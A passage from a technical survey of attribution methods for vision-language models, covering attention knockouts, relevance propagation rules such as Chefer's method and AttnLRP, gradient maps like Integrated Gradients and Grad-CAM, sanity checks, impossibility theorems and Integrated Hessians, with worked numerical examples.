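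These experiments mostly concern short answers or plain descriptions. Osaka and colleagues asked whether the same holds when a model reasons in writing before it answers. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-32B on drawings of coloured shapes and on counting questions about real photographs. When the model answered directly, it needed the image only while it processed the question, and blocking access to the image afterwards caused no measurable loss of accuracy. When it reasoned step by step, blocking access from the start of its response lowered accuracy on one set of drawings by 24 to 28 percentage points, depending on the run settings. The loss was smaller when the block began later, and small when it began after 64 tokens. It disappeared when the researchers supplied the colours of the shapes as text, but not when they supplied a description without the colours.

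It would be natural to conclude that the model stops needing the image once it has written down what it saw. A further experiment shows that this is only part of the story. The authors took the first 64 tokens of a response, replayed exactly the same text with or without image access for the question's tokens, and then blocked the image for the rest of the response. The task was to count shapes of one colour in one quarter of a drawing:

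| Opening text written with image access for the question? | Image access for the question on replay? | Accuracy, image left available | Accuracy, image blocked after token 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87% | 81% |
| Yes | No | 80% | 66% |
| No | Yes | 83% | 67% |
| No | No | 69% | 33% |

The text was the same in both cases, but the block lowered the score by 6 points in one and 14 in the other, or by 16 and 36 with the weaker opening. Always giving the same number would also score 33%, the lowest result. The model's hidden vectors evidently carry visual information that its text doesn't contain.

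When cutting a path doesn't lower accuracy, the result is harder to interpret than when it does. Osaka and colleagues point out that other paths may compensate, so unchanged accuracy doesn't show that the image went unused. If the image reaches the answer both directly and through the question, and either path is enough, then cutting only one leaves accuracy unchanged, as with any two redundant inputs. Only cutting both would reveal that the answer depends on the image.

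A positive loss is also hard to interpret, because blocking attention might disrupt the model in general. To test for this, the authors left the attention in place and replaced the image's stored keys and values with those from a second drawing, recoloured so that the correct count was different. Swaps made before the model had written down the relevant colours shifted its answers towards the count in the second drawing, while later swaps produced no observable shift. General disruption would not push answers towards one particular wrong number, so the model was using the image's content at the earlier stage. The authors have shown this for one model and one artificial task.

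## Tracing relevance through attention layers

Blocking attention between groups of tokens shows which links a model depends on, but each group requires another run. Attention rollout needs only one run, but it gives the same map for every answer and has no rule for layers in which one modality attends to another. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) addresses both of rollout's limitations. It uses gradients to tie the map to one answer and keeps separate maps for links within and between modalities.

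### The update rules

The method uses four relevance maps. R^tt links text tokens to text tokens, and R^ii links image tokens to image tokens. R^ti has a row for each text token and a column for each image token, and R^it is the reverse. Before the first attention layer, no token contains information from any other, so R^tt and R^ii start as identity matrices, and R^ti and R^it start as zeros. The analyst then updates the maps at each attention layer, from first to last.

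Each update needs a single table per layer, so the heads have to be combined first. If A is a head's table of attention weights and ∇A holds the derivatives of the chosen answer's score with respect to those weights, the combined table is

Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and ⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose two heads give a patch weights of 0.8 and 0.6, and the derivatives are 0.5 and −0.5. The products are 0.4 and −0.3, the second becomes 0, and the average is 0.2. A plain average of the weights would be 0.7.

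In a text self-attention layer, two maps change:

R^tt ← R^tt + Ā R^tt

R^ti ← R^ti + Ā R^ti

Adding the old map accounts for the residual connection. The second line covers image content that a word picked up in an earlier layer, since a token that attends to the word now receives some of it. In a co-attention layer where text tokens attend to the image, the rules are

R^ti ← R^ti + (R̄^tt)ᵀ Ā R̄^ii

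R^tt ← R^tt + Ā R^it

Here R̄^tt and R̄^ii are normalised copies of the within-modality maps. Each is formed by subtracting the identity matrix from the map, dividing each row by its sum, and adding the identity back. This gives equal weight to a token's original content and to the content mixed in from its own modality. Without normalisation, the mixed-in part would usually be too small, because multiplying by gradients shrinks it. The second line accounts for text content that the image tokens already held and that now returns to the text. The image stream follows the same rules with the modalities swapped.

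In a small example, the input is two image patches and two text tokens, the word "cat" and an extra classification token. The model computes its answer from the classification token's final vector. One self-attention layer has already run in each stream, since otherwise the normalisation would divide zero by zero. In the text stream, that layer's combined weights were 0.2 and 0.2 for the classification token and 0 and 0.4 for "cat". Each patch attended only to itself, so R̄^ii is twice the identity matrix. The co-attention layer runs next, followed by another text self-attention layer with combined weights of 0.1 and 0.5 for the classification token and 0 and 0.3 for "cat".

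| Matrix | Columns | Row of the classification token | Row of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| R^tt after the first layer | classification token, "cat" | 1.2, 0.2 | 0, 1.4 |
| R̄^tt | classification token, "cat" | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 2 |
| Ā of the co-attention layer | patch 1, patch 2 | 0.2, 0 | 0, 0.4 |
| R^ti after co-attention | patch 1, patch 2 | 0.6, 0 | 0.2, 1.6 |
| R^ti after the last layer | patch 1, patch 2 | 0.76, 0.8 | 0.26, 2.08 |

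After co-attention, the classification token's row is 2 × (1.5 × 0.2, 0) = (0.6, 0). The last layer changes it to (0.6, 0) + 0.1 × (0.6, 0) + 0.5 × (0.2, 1.6) = (0.76, 0.8), which are the final scores of patches 1 and 2. The classification token's row of R^tt gives the scores of the text tokens, 1.32 and 0.92. Patch 2 scores higher than patch 1 even though the classification token never attended to patch 2 directly, because patch 2's content reached it through the word "cat".

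The 0.2 in the row for "cat" looks wrong because "cat" never attended to patch 1. This value comes from the transpose in the co-attention rule. The classification token had absorbed part of the word before it attended to patch 1, and the transposed product assigns that link to "cat" as an input word. However, the next self-attention update uses the row as if it described the contents of the vector at that position, which holds nothing from patch 1, so it passes on 0.1 too much. The practical effect is probably small. When Chefer and colleagues dropped both self-attention factors from the rule, their scores on the model LXMERT changed by about a point at most.

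A single-stream model such as VisualBERT needs only the first self-attention rule, which the analyst applies to one joint map over all tokens.

### Removing tokens and outlining objects

Chefer and colleagues tested the maps on LXMERT, which has co-attention layers, and on VisualBERT, with 10,000 random questions from the validation set of the VQA benchmark. They removed tokens from one modality at a time and left the other intact, as in a deletion curve, but they measured accuracy instead of confidence and ran each test in both orders. The areas under the accuracy curve for LXMERT were:

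| Method | Image, least relevant first (higher is better) | Image, most relevant first (lower is better) | Text, least relevant first (higher is better) | Text, most relevant first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues' rules | 63.2 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 21.6 |
| Their earlier method | 61.5 | 52.8 | 48.2 | 21.7 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 61.3 | 54.2 | 38.3 | 32.6 |
| Rollout | 58.6 | 57.2 | 32.1 | 39.3 |
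| Their rules without adding the old map | 60.4 | 60.4 | 41.7 | 41.7 |

The last row serves as a baseline because its areas are the same in both directions, which means its ranking carried no information. The full rules gain about 3 points over this baseline in one image test and 9 in the other. On text, rollout did worse than no ranking, because accuracy fell faster when the researchers removed the words it rated least important than when they removed those it rated most important.

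LXMERT kept most of its accuracy even after losing more than 80% of its image tokens, starting with the least relevant. This is only partly evidence that the relevance ranking is good. LXMERT receives only 36 detected regions per image, and Chefer and colleagues note that the top region is usually enough for the answer. The question also stays intact, and accuracy stays above zero even with every image token removed.

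On VisualBERT, the new rules performed about as well as the earlier method, and clearly better on text. In a pure self-attention model, the two methods differ only in how they weight the attention heads. The earlier method weights them using layer-wise relevance propagation, a more complicated procedure described below. The paper introducing the new rules concluded that this procedure was unnecessary.

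They also tested the method on DETR, an object detector trained only to draw boxes around objects and label them. For each detected object in 5,000 photographs from the COCO dataset, they split the corresponding row of the relevance map into foreground and background and compared the result with human-drawn outlines. Average precision was 13.1, compared with 7.2 for their earlier method, the second best, and 0.1 for rollout. They lowered the required overlap with the outline from 0.5 to 0.2 and excluded small objects to get these figures. At a stricter overlap threshold, their method was only two to three times better than chance. The test supports the co-attention rules, since DETR's decoder attends to the encoded image through co-attention layers. But it provides no evidence about interactions between modalities, because DETR's only input is an image.

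### What the image-text map measures

Each entry of R^ti is a sum over paths of attention links from a patch to a text token. Apart from normalisation, each path contributes the product of the gradient-weighted attention values along it. A large entry means that strong links, each of which raises the answer's score, connect the patch to the token. It doesn't mean that the patch's effect depends on the text.

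In the two-patch example from the previous section, a word attends to values of +1 and −1 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so the layer's output is 0.8. The derivative of the output with respect to each weight is the patch's value, so the products are 0.9 and −0.1, and dropping the negative one leaves combined weights of 0.9 and 0. The second difference is zero for a model whose attention weights are the same for every question, and 3.2 for one whose weights swap when the question is about the dog. Yet both models get the same map for the question about the cat, because the calculation uses only one of the four runs that a second difference needs.

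Dropping the −0.1 also loses information. As with rollout, the map can't show that a patch counts against the answer. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) also points out this weakness. Since no entry can be negative, the map can't mark redundancy either.

In a dual encoder, no text token attends to any image patch, so R^ti would stay at zero even though the similarity score usually contains an interaction between text and image. Researchers still use the method on these models, and *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç et al., 2026) lists it as CheferCAM. When applied to a dual encoder, the method traces relevance inside one encoder, and the text affects the image map only through the gradient of the similarity score.

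### Weighted accumulation

Chefer and colleagues add a token's old content and its newly attended content without asking which of the two mattered more to the answer. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation*, weight them instead. With one joint map R over all text and image tokens, and with each row of Ā rescaled to sum to one, their update is

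R ← α R + β Ā R, where β = 1 − α.

To find α, the method multiplies every entry of the token vectors before and after attention by the derivative of the answer's score, and sets negative products to zero. It then divides each entry's "before" product by the sum of its "before" and "after" products, and α is the average of these ratios. If a word's row is (1, 0) and attention brings in (0.2, 0.8), the new row is (0.6, 0.4) with α = 0.5 and (0.92, 0.08) with α = 0.9. Each layer has only one α, so a word that attention changes a lot gets the same weighting as a word it barely changes.

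They tested this on CLIPmapper, a small transformer they trained on top of frozen CLIP encoders, using 10,000 held-out questions. The method beat Chefer and colleagues' rules when they removed words. For removed image patches, they report an advantage only over rollout, so there is no sign yet that the weighting helps with images.

Huang and colleagues also build what they call an interaction map. They trace each layer's cross-modal attention back to the original words and patches, sum the results across layers, and multiply the word-to-patch and patch-to-word maps entry by entry, so an entry is large only if the links are strong in both directions. In their example, the map is almost uniform. Like R^ti, it comes from a single pair of inputs, so it is no closer to a second difference.

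For models that write long answers, *GLIMPSE* (2025) adds a step that merges the relevance maps of all generated tokens into one. It computes each token's map with one backward pass, weighting attention by positive gradients and propagating it through the layers. A token counts for more in the merged map if it aligns well with the prompt and the image and if the model generated it with high confidence.

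### Layer-wise relevance propagation and AttnLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2015, works in the other direction. It starts from the answer's score and hands it back, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. The total is supposed to stay the same at every layer, a property called conservation. If a linear layer computes z_j = Σ_i w_ji x_i, input i receives

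R_i = Σ_j w_ji x_i R_j / (z_j + ε),

where the small number ε prevents division by zero. For example, if z = 6 − 2 = 4 and the relevance of z is 4, the two inputs receive 6 and −2. Counter-evidence therefore keeps its sign. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) applied LRP to transformers to score attention heads, but stopped before the input tokens.

Attention is awkward for LRP because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and because of the softmax. AttnLRP has a rule for each. An attention layer computes O_jp = Σ_i A_ji V_ip, where A holds the attention weights and V the value vectors. Each term of the sum receives relevance in proportion to its size, and its two factors share this equally:

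R(A_ji) = Σ_p A_ji V_ip R(O_jp) / (2 O_jp + ε).

The rule for V_ip is the same except that the sum runs over j. Without the factor of 2, the layer would pass back twice the relevance it received. In the two-patch example, the terms are 0.9 and −0.1, so the attention weights receive 0.45 and −0.05, and the values receive the same.

For a softmax with inputs x_i and outputs s_i, the rule is

R(x_i) = x_i (R(s_i) − s_i Σ_j R(s_j)).

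*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) explains that Achtibat and colleagues' rule for the softmax amounts to multiplying each input by its gradient at that layer. For example, attention scores of about 2.2 and 0 produce weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose the first weight has a relevance of 0.45 and the two weights together have 0.4. The first score then receives 2.2 × (0.45 − 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 0.2 and the second receives 0, so half of the relevance is lost. Achtibat and colleagues assign the missing half to a hidden constant, because a softmax produces equal, nonzero weights even when all its inputs are zero. Some earlier versions of LRP instead kept the total relevance unchanged through the softmax. When Achtibat and colleagues tried two such rules on LLaMa 2-7b, relevance values reached around 10^15, compared with a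 range of −4 to 4 under their own rule.

The product rule applies again to the attention scores, so the query and the key each get half of the remaining relevance. Relevance passes through normalisation layers unchanged. *Revisiting LRP* argues that these methods ignore positional encoding, and so break conservation there too.

In the paper that introduced it, AttnLRP did best in deletion-style tests on language models and image classifiers. *Saliency-R1* (2026) later used it as a baseline on a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

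An older variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance through the values. In the two-patch example, the patches' values get 0.9 and −0.1 and the question gets nothing. This seems a bad choice for multimodal models, since the interaction in this example comes entirely from the question changing the weights. But *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that on text classification with BERT, CP-LRP agreed better than AttnLRP with the effect of removing each word. Ignoring the weights helped most in the middle and late layers. One reason the paper suggests is that AttnLRP's softmax rule relies on a local linear approximation, which can be badly wrong when a whole word is removed.

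They also showed that AttnLRP can give different explanations of the same function. Take x1·x2·x3 with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so that the output is 24. If the network multiplies x1 and x2 first, the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies x2 and x3 first, they are 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24, whatever the order. (No method that conserves relevance could reproduce those three effects, since they add up to 72.)

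The same equal split hides interactions. For the product t·v with t = 2 and v = 3, AttnLRP gives each input a score of 3. The additive function 1.5t + v also equals 6 at that point, and its inputs also score 3 each. The second difference distinguishes the two functions. With zero as the reference input, it is 6 for the product and 0 for the sum.

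## First-order gradient maps

First-order gradient maps use the first derivatives of the answer's score with respect to the input. They give each pixel or word its own score but do not score pairs of them. This method is simpler than weighting attention links with gradients, as Chefer and colleagues do, or layer-wise relevance propagation, which needs a special rule for each kind of layer.

### Four formulas

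Suppose a model receives a photograph of a red ball and the question "What colour is the ball?", and let S be its logit for "red". The input x consists of the image's pixel values and the question's word embeddings (the vectors that represent the words). The plain gradient, ∂S/∂x, is the rate at which S changes with each of these numbers. An embedding has hundreds of entries, so the analyst has to combine their derivatives into one score per word, for example by taking the length of the gradient vector.

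An input can be important even when its gradient is zero. For example, suppose a model's score is min(t + v, 1), where t and v are single numbers representing the text and the image. When both equal 1, a small change in either leaves the score at 1, so both derivatives are zero, but setting both inputs to 0 would lower the score to 0.

Input times gradient, x ⊙ ∂S/∂x, multiplies each feature's derivative by its value. For a linear score w·x, each feature's attribution is its own term, w_i x_i. But a feature with the value zero always gets zero attribution, so if zero encodes black, a black pixel gets none even when the answer depends on its being black.

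Integrated Gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with both problems by choosing a reference input x̄ and averaging the gradient along the straight line from x̄ to x:

IG_i = (x_i − x̄_i) ∫ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x_i dα, for α from 0 to 1.

Integrated gradients scores add up to S(x) − S(x̄), a property called completeness. For min(t + v, 1) at t = v = 1 with a reference of zero, both derivatives are 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so each input scores 0.5. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claim that this is the only method with certain desirable properties. It gives four sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies.

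For visual question answering, the analyst needs a reference input for each modality. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) used an empty question made of padding. Changing high-scoring words changed the model's answer, while changing low-scoring ones did not. The paper used this finding to attack models for which words like "a" and "the" scored high. *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (2020) made models fail in a similar way by adding high-scoring words with no content to the questions.

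*Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) applies the method to a current vision-language model. The baseline replaces the user's text with padding and the picture with a black image. The paper takes gradients at the language model's first transformer block, approximates the integral with eight steps, and reports each modality's share of the total absolute score. Completeness doesn't hold for absolute values. If two patches score +3 and −3 and a word scores +1, the image's net contribution is zero, but its share is 6/7.

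Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed for convolutional networks, works on feature maps instead of pixels. A feature map A^k is a grid of activations for one channel k that keeps the rough layout of the picture. With Z positions in the grid, the method computes

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S/∂A^k_ij and map = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k).

Suppose there are two channels and two positions. The first channel has activations of 3 and 0 and gradients of 0.4 and 0.2, so its weight is 0.3. The second has activations of 1 and 2 and gradients of −0.1 and −0.3, so its weight is −0.2. The weighted sums are 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 at the first position and 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 at the second, which the ReLU sets to 0. For a question about a picture, S is the answer's logit. The map covers only the image. If the network computes the feature maps before it processes the question, the question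 can affect the map only through the weights α_k.

### Early maps for visual question answering

*Towards Transparent AI Systems* (Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2016) was among the first papers to make gradient maps for multimodal models. Its model encoded the image with a convolutional network and the question with a recurrent one, then combined the two vectors to choose an answer. The paper treated the model as approximately linear around one image and question, and ranked pixels and words by the size of their derivatives. For the image it used guided backpropagation, which produces a sharper map by discarding negative derivatives at every ReLU during the backward pass.

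One study compared maps of the image regions that mattered to a model's answer with maps of where people looked for the answer, using 1,374 pairs of image and question. The rank correlation with the human maps was 0.29 for guided backpropagation and 0.17 for covering one square of the image at a time. The correlation between different people's maps was 0.62. In the questions, the most important words were usually ones such as "what" and "where", followed by adjectives and nouns. The model had no attention mechanism, so the study was early evidence that a model without one could still rely on relevant parts of the picture.

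Selvaraju and colleagues found the same with Grad-CAM. They also noticed that guided backpropagation's sharper maps are almost identical for "cat" and "dog" in a photograph of both, whereas Grad-CAM highlights the right animal for each, so sharpness is a poor reason to prefer a map.

### LLaVA-CAM and the Token Activation Map

Current vision-language models write their answers one token at a time, so making a heat map requires choosing which token's score to differentiate. *SurgXBench* (2025), a benchmark for surgery, applies Grad-CAM to a single generated token and warns that the result doesn't fully capture the model's reasoning.

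*From Redundancy to Relevance* (Zhang, Quan and colleagues, 2024) introduced LLaVA-CAM, which instead adds up the scores of all the answer's tokens. The method differentiates this sum with respect to the token vectors in a chosen layer of the language model, forms a weighted sum over channels as Grad-CAM does, and arranges the values for LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens in a grid. It then repeats the calculation on copies of the image with random noise added and averages the maps. The paper gives no formula for the channel weights.

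In LLaVA-1.5, the maps concentrated on relevant regions in early layers and scattered in deeper ones, starting at about layer 12 for science questions and layer 18 for questions about text in images. Removing all the image tokens from the layer where the scattering began didn't hurt accuracy, which rose from 65.0% to 66.5% on the science questions. This agrees with the attention knockouts, in which the question's tokens had already taken up the image information by the middle layers. A scattered map from a deep layer therefore doesn't mean that the answer didn't depend on the image.

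If we average the gradients over all positions, Grad-CAM in the last layer reduces to an older method, class activation mapping (CAM). The model predicts the next token from the final vector at the last position, so the final vectors at the image positions don't affect that prediction and their gradients are zero. Only the last position contributes to the average, and its gradient (leaving aside normalisation) is w, the classifier's weight vector for the predicted token. The map is then the dot product of each image position's vector with w.

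Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, also treat the two methods as equivalent in these models and build on the simpler one, so their Token Activation Map (TAM) needs no gradients at all. They noticed that maps for related words resemble each other. If a caption has already mentioned a plate, the map for "fork" tends to highlight the plate too. TAM removes this overlap in four steps:

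1. Compute a map for the word, and one for each earlier token in the prompt and answer, by multiplying the image positions' final vectors by that token's classifier weights and setting negative values to zero.
2. Average the earlier tokens' maps, giving more weight to tokens that are closely related to the word.
3. Multiply this average by the factor s that brings it closest to the word's map in squared error, subtract it, and set negative values to zero.
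4. Smooth the result with a filter that removes isolated bright spots.

Suppose the map for "fork" is (4, 6, 0) on the fork, the plate and the background, and the average of the earlier maps is (1, 3, 0). Then s = (4 + 18)/(1 + 9) = 2.2, the difference is (1.8, −0.6, 0), and the map becomes (1.8, 0, 0), so its peak moves from the plate to the fork.

TAM is probably better understood as a way to locate objects than as an explanation of how the model chose a word. Its starting map measures how strongly the classifier would predict "fork" from each image position, but the model never uses those predictions. Li and colleagues call the subtraction "estimated causal inference", but it compares maps from a single run without changing the input.

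They also judge their maps by overlap with hand-drawn outlines, which tests plausibility. They avoid deletion tests because masking the image changes the text that the model generates. *Saliency-R1* avoids this problem by measuring how likely the model's original response remains as the image is masked. In Ky and colleagues' test for cross-modal interaction, LLaVA-CAM and TAM improved on a random ranking by less than input-times-gradient and Integrated Gradients did. All four did worse than the attention-based methods.

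### The same scores with and without an interaction

None of these maps can establish that a model combined its inputs. Let t = v = 1, with 0 as the reference, and compare the product f = tv with the average g = (t + v)/2. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the derivative of tv with respect to t is v, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5. By symmetry, v also scores 0.5. The derivatives of g are 0.5 everywhere, so its scores are the same. The capped sum from earlier makes a third case:

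| Function | Plain gradient for t and v | Integrated Gradients for t and v | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| tv | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | +1 |
| (t + v)/2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| min(t + v, 1) | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1 |

Integrated Gradients gives identical scores to a synergy, an additive function and a redundancy. The plain gradient differs between the three, but it doesn't identify the interaction either. At t = v = 1, the additive function t + v − 1 has the same value and gradient as tv, so their input-times-gradient scores are also the same.

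At any point, a smooth function has the same value and gradient as its tangent plane there, which is additive. Similarly, if Integrated Gradients gives scores of a and b at t = v = 1, the additive function a·t + b·v gets the same scores. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* states that it doesn't address interactions between features.

### Changing the question

Two gradient maps can do what one can't. In an additive model, the gradient with respect to the image comes from the image's own term and doesn't depend on the text. So if we keep the image fixed, change the question and find that the image gradient changes, the model isn't additive. In terms of derivatives, the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂t∂v is nonzero somewhere between the two questions. (Second-order methods turn this derivative itself into a score.)

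For tv, the image gradient is t, so it falls from 1 to 0 when t does. For (t + v)/2, it stays at 0.5. The test also works on the two image patches from the section on attention, where the gradient with respect to the patches' values is the pair of attention weights. If the model attends to different patches for the cat and the dog, the gradient changes from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9). If the weights are fixed, the gradient doesn't change.

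The analyst has to differentiate the same output both times. Most tools explain whichever answer the model gives, so for "What colour is the ball?" and "What shape is the ball?" the analyst would be comparing the gradient of "red" with the gradient of "round", which can differ even in an additive model. It is also best to compare raw gradients rather than rescaled heat maps.

In large networks, changing the question will nearly always change the image gradient somewhat, so the size of the change matters. A paraphrase is a useful baseline. If rewording the question changes the gradient as much as asking about a different object does, the interaction may have little to do with the question's meaning.

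The choice of output matters even more, as it does for the second difference. In the earlier additive model, the logit is −2 for the image alone and 0 for both inputs. The gradient of a two-class probability is the gradient of the logit multiplied by p(1 − p), which is about 0.105 for the image alone and 0.25 for both inputs. Adding the text therefore more than doubles the image gradient of the probability, even though the image gradient of the logit stays the same.

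With two classes, this at least leaves the pattern of the map unchanged. With more, the softmax gives

∂p_c/∂v = p_c (∂z_c/∂v − Σ_k p_k ∂z_k/∂v),

where z_k is the logit of class k. The question changes the probabilities p_k, and with them the mixture of the classes' gradients, so even the pattern can change in a model whose logits are all additive. Differentiating a logit, or better the difference between two logits, avoids this. Goyal and colleagues differentiated the probability, so a difference between their maps for two questions wouldn't be enough to show an interaction in the logits.

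Some maps don't work in this test. Guided backpropagation, for example, can produce a false positive because it doesn't compute a true derivative. The function ReLU(t + v) − ReLU(−t − v) equals t + v, so its image gradient is always 1. With v = 1, guided backpropagation gives 1 when t = 1 but 0 when t = −2, because it discards the negative derivative at the second ReLU. Grad-CAM is safe to use if the network computes its feature maps before the question enters. If those feature maps already depend on the text, they can change with the question even when the gradient doesn't.

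An image gradient that stays the same when the question changes is weaker evidence, because it covers only one image. For example, the function t·ReLU(v − 2), where t represents the question and v the image, has an interaction when v is above 2, but at v = 1 its gradient with respect to v is zero for every question.

Integrated Gradients can recover the second difference if it is run over the image alone twice, once with the actual question and once with a blank one. The scores sum to f(t, v) − f(t, v0) in the first run and f(t0, v) − f(t0, v0) in the second, and the second difference is the first total minus the second. The totals are 1 and 0 for tv, 0.5 and 0.5 for the average, and 0 and 1 for the capped sum, which gives +1, 0 and −1, as in the table. Subtracting the second map from the first pixel by pixel also indicates which parts of the image the interaction involves, though the result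 depends on the references and on the straight path from v0 to v.

### Randomising the model

A gradient map should depend on what the model has learned, but some popular ones barely do. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in two ways. They replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer starting at the output, and compared the maps before and after. They also compared maps from properly trained networks with maps from networks that had been trained to memorise shuffled labels.

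The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation maps, alone or multiplied by Grad-CAM, hardly changed when the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation's maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. This casts doubt on Goyal and colleagues' image maps, because some of the maps' agreement with people may come from the outlines of objects rather than from what the model learned.

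For Integrated Gradients and input times gradient, randomising the top layers was enough to remove any correlation between the signed scores before and after randomisation, but the absolute values still traced the shape of the bird in the photograph. Both methods multiply the gradient by the input, so the image remains visible in the map whatever the gradient is.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the checks depends on the data. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in a trained model and gave a visibly different map for a model with random weights. The checks can rule out a method for a given task, but passing them doesn't show that a map is faithful. They also don't test whether a map captures interactions. A linear model has no interactions, yet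 its gradient passes because it is the weight vector, which changes whenever the weights do.

### What complete and linear methods can't tell

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that applies even to single features. The theorem covers methods that are complete, in the sense above, and linear, meaning that each feature in an additive model gets the score it would get alone. These methods include Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the others.

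A user wants to know how the model behaves when one feature changes slightly, for example whether raising it would raise the output. The theorem assumes that the reference, or at least some of the references if there are several, lies outside the neighbourhood of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include functions with any given behaviour inside the neighbourhood and simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption.

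Under these assumptions, for any rule that decides between two behaviours from the attribution scores alone,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where the two terms are the rule's worst-case chances of a correct verdict under the first and the second behaviour. A coin flip reaches this bound.

An example with one feature, an input of 1 and a reference of 0 shows why. The first model is f(x) = x. The second rises from 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.75, then falls to 1 at x = 1. Both go from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 in each case. But raising the input slightly raises the first output and lowers the second. The plain gradient distinguishes them, because it is 1 for the first model and −2 for the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always do this for small enough changes.

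The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that every Integrated Gradients map is misleading. The paper therefore also tests networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets, checking whether the scores show which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output is sensitive to that feature at all. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every test. The plain gradient did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to random. The tests changed features by up to a tenth of their range, which is further than a derivative can be relied on.

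In the change-the-question test, a changed gradient therefore proves an interaction but may not predict what a larger edit to the image would do. This does not affect the subtraction of two Integrated Gradients totals, which relies only on completeness. Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding what one wants to know and then running the model on many altered inputs. This is reliable, but they estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to detect, with over 90% sensitivity, whether a model responds to any of ten pixels.

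Correlated inputs cause a separate problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are collinear (one is nearly a linear function of another). This is because equally accurate models can rely on such features in different orders. A photograph and its caption often overlap in this way, so one model may rely more on the image while an equally good model relies more on the text, and a ranking that is faithful to one can be wrong for the other.

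## Second-order gradients, which score pairs of image regions and words

Second-order gradient methods score each pair of a word and an image region by differentiating the model's output twice, once with respect to the word and once with respect to the region. These scores can show which words the model combines with which parts of the image, whereas comparing image gradients for two questions can show only that the model combines its inputs.

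### From the mixed derivative to the second difference

Let the single numbers t and v again stand for the text and the image. The mixed derivative ∂²f/∂t∂v is the rate at which the image gradient ∂f/∂v changes as t changes. For an additive model it is zero everywhere, because the image gradient doesn't depend on the text.

The mixed derivative describes a single point, while the second difference compares the input with a reference. Integration connects the two. Integrating over the image first gives

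∫ ∂²f(t′, v′)/∂t∂v dv′ = ∂f(t′, v)/∂t − ∂f(t′, v0)/∂t, for v′ from v0 to v.

Integrating the right-hand side over t′, from t0 to t, then gives

f(t, v) − f(t0, v) − f(t, v0) + f(t0, v0) = D.

The double integral covers the rectangle where t ranges from t0 to t and v ranges from v0 to v. For the product tv, the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, and the rectangle from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has an area of 1, so D = 1. With real inputs, each pair of a text feature and an image feature has its own integral. These integrals add up to D, so they divide the model's interaction among the pairs.

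Evaluating the mixed derivative only at the input, rather than integrating it, requires less computation but is less reliable. For the capped sum min(t + v, 1) at t = v = 1, it gives zero instead of the second difference of −1.

### Integrated Hessians

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, introduced Integrated Hessians, which applies Integrated Gradients to its own output. (The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives.) The Integrated Gradients score of feature i is itself a function of the input, so one can ask how much feature j contributed to it. For two different features, the answer is

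Γ_ij = (x_i − x̄_i)(x_j − x̄_j) ∫∫ αβ ∂²f(x̄ + αβ(x − x̄))/∂x_i∂x_j dα dβ, for α and β from 0 to 1.

Each feature also has its own term, Γ_ii, which equals its Integrated Gradients score minus its interactions with all other features. All the terms sum to f(x) − f(x̄).

XOR, in its smooth form t + v − 2tv, shows what this adds. With 0 as the reference, Integrated Gradients gives each bit a score of 0 when both bits are 1, the same as when both are 0. When both are 1, Integrated Hessians gives each bit +0.5 for itself and −0.5 for its interaction with the other, so it distinguishes an input where the effects cancel from one where neither bit has an effect. Janizek and colleagues found the same negative interaction in a neural network that computes XOR.

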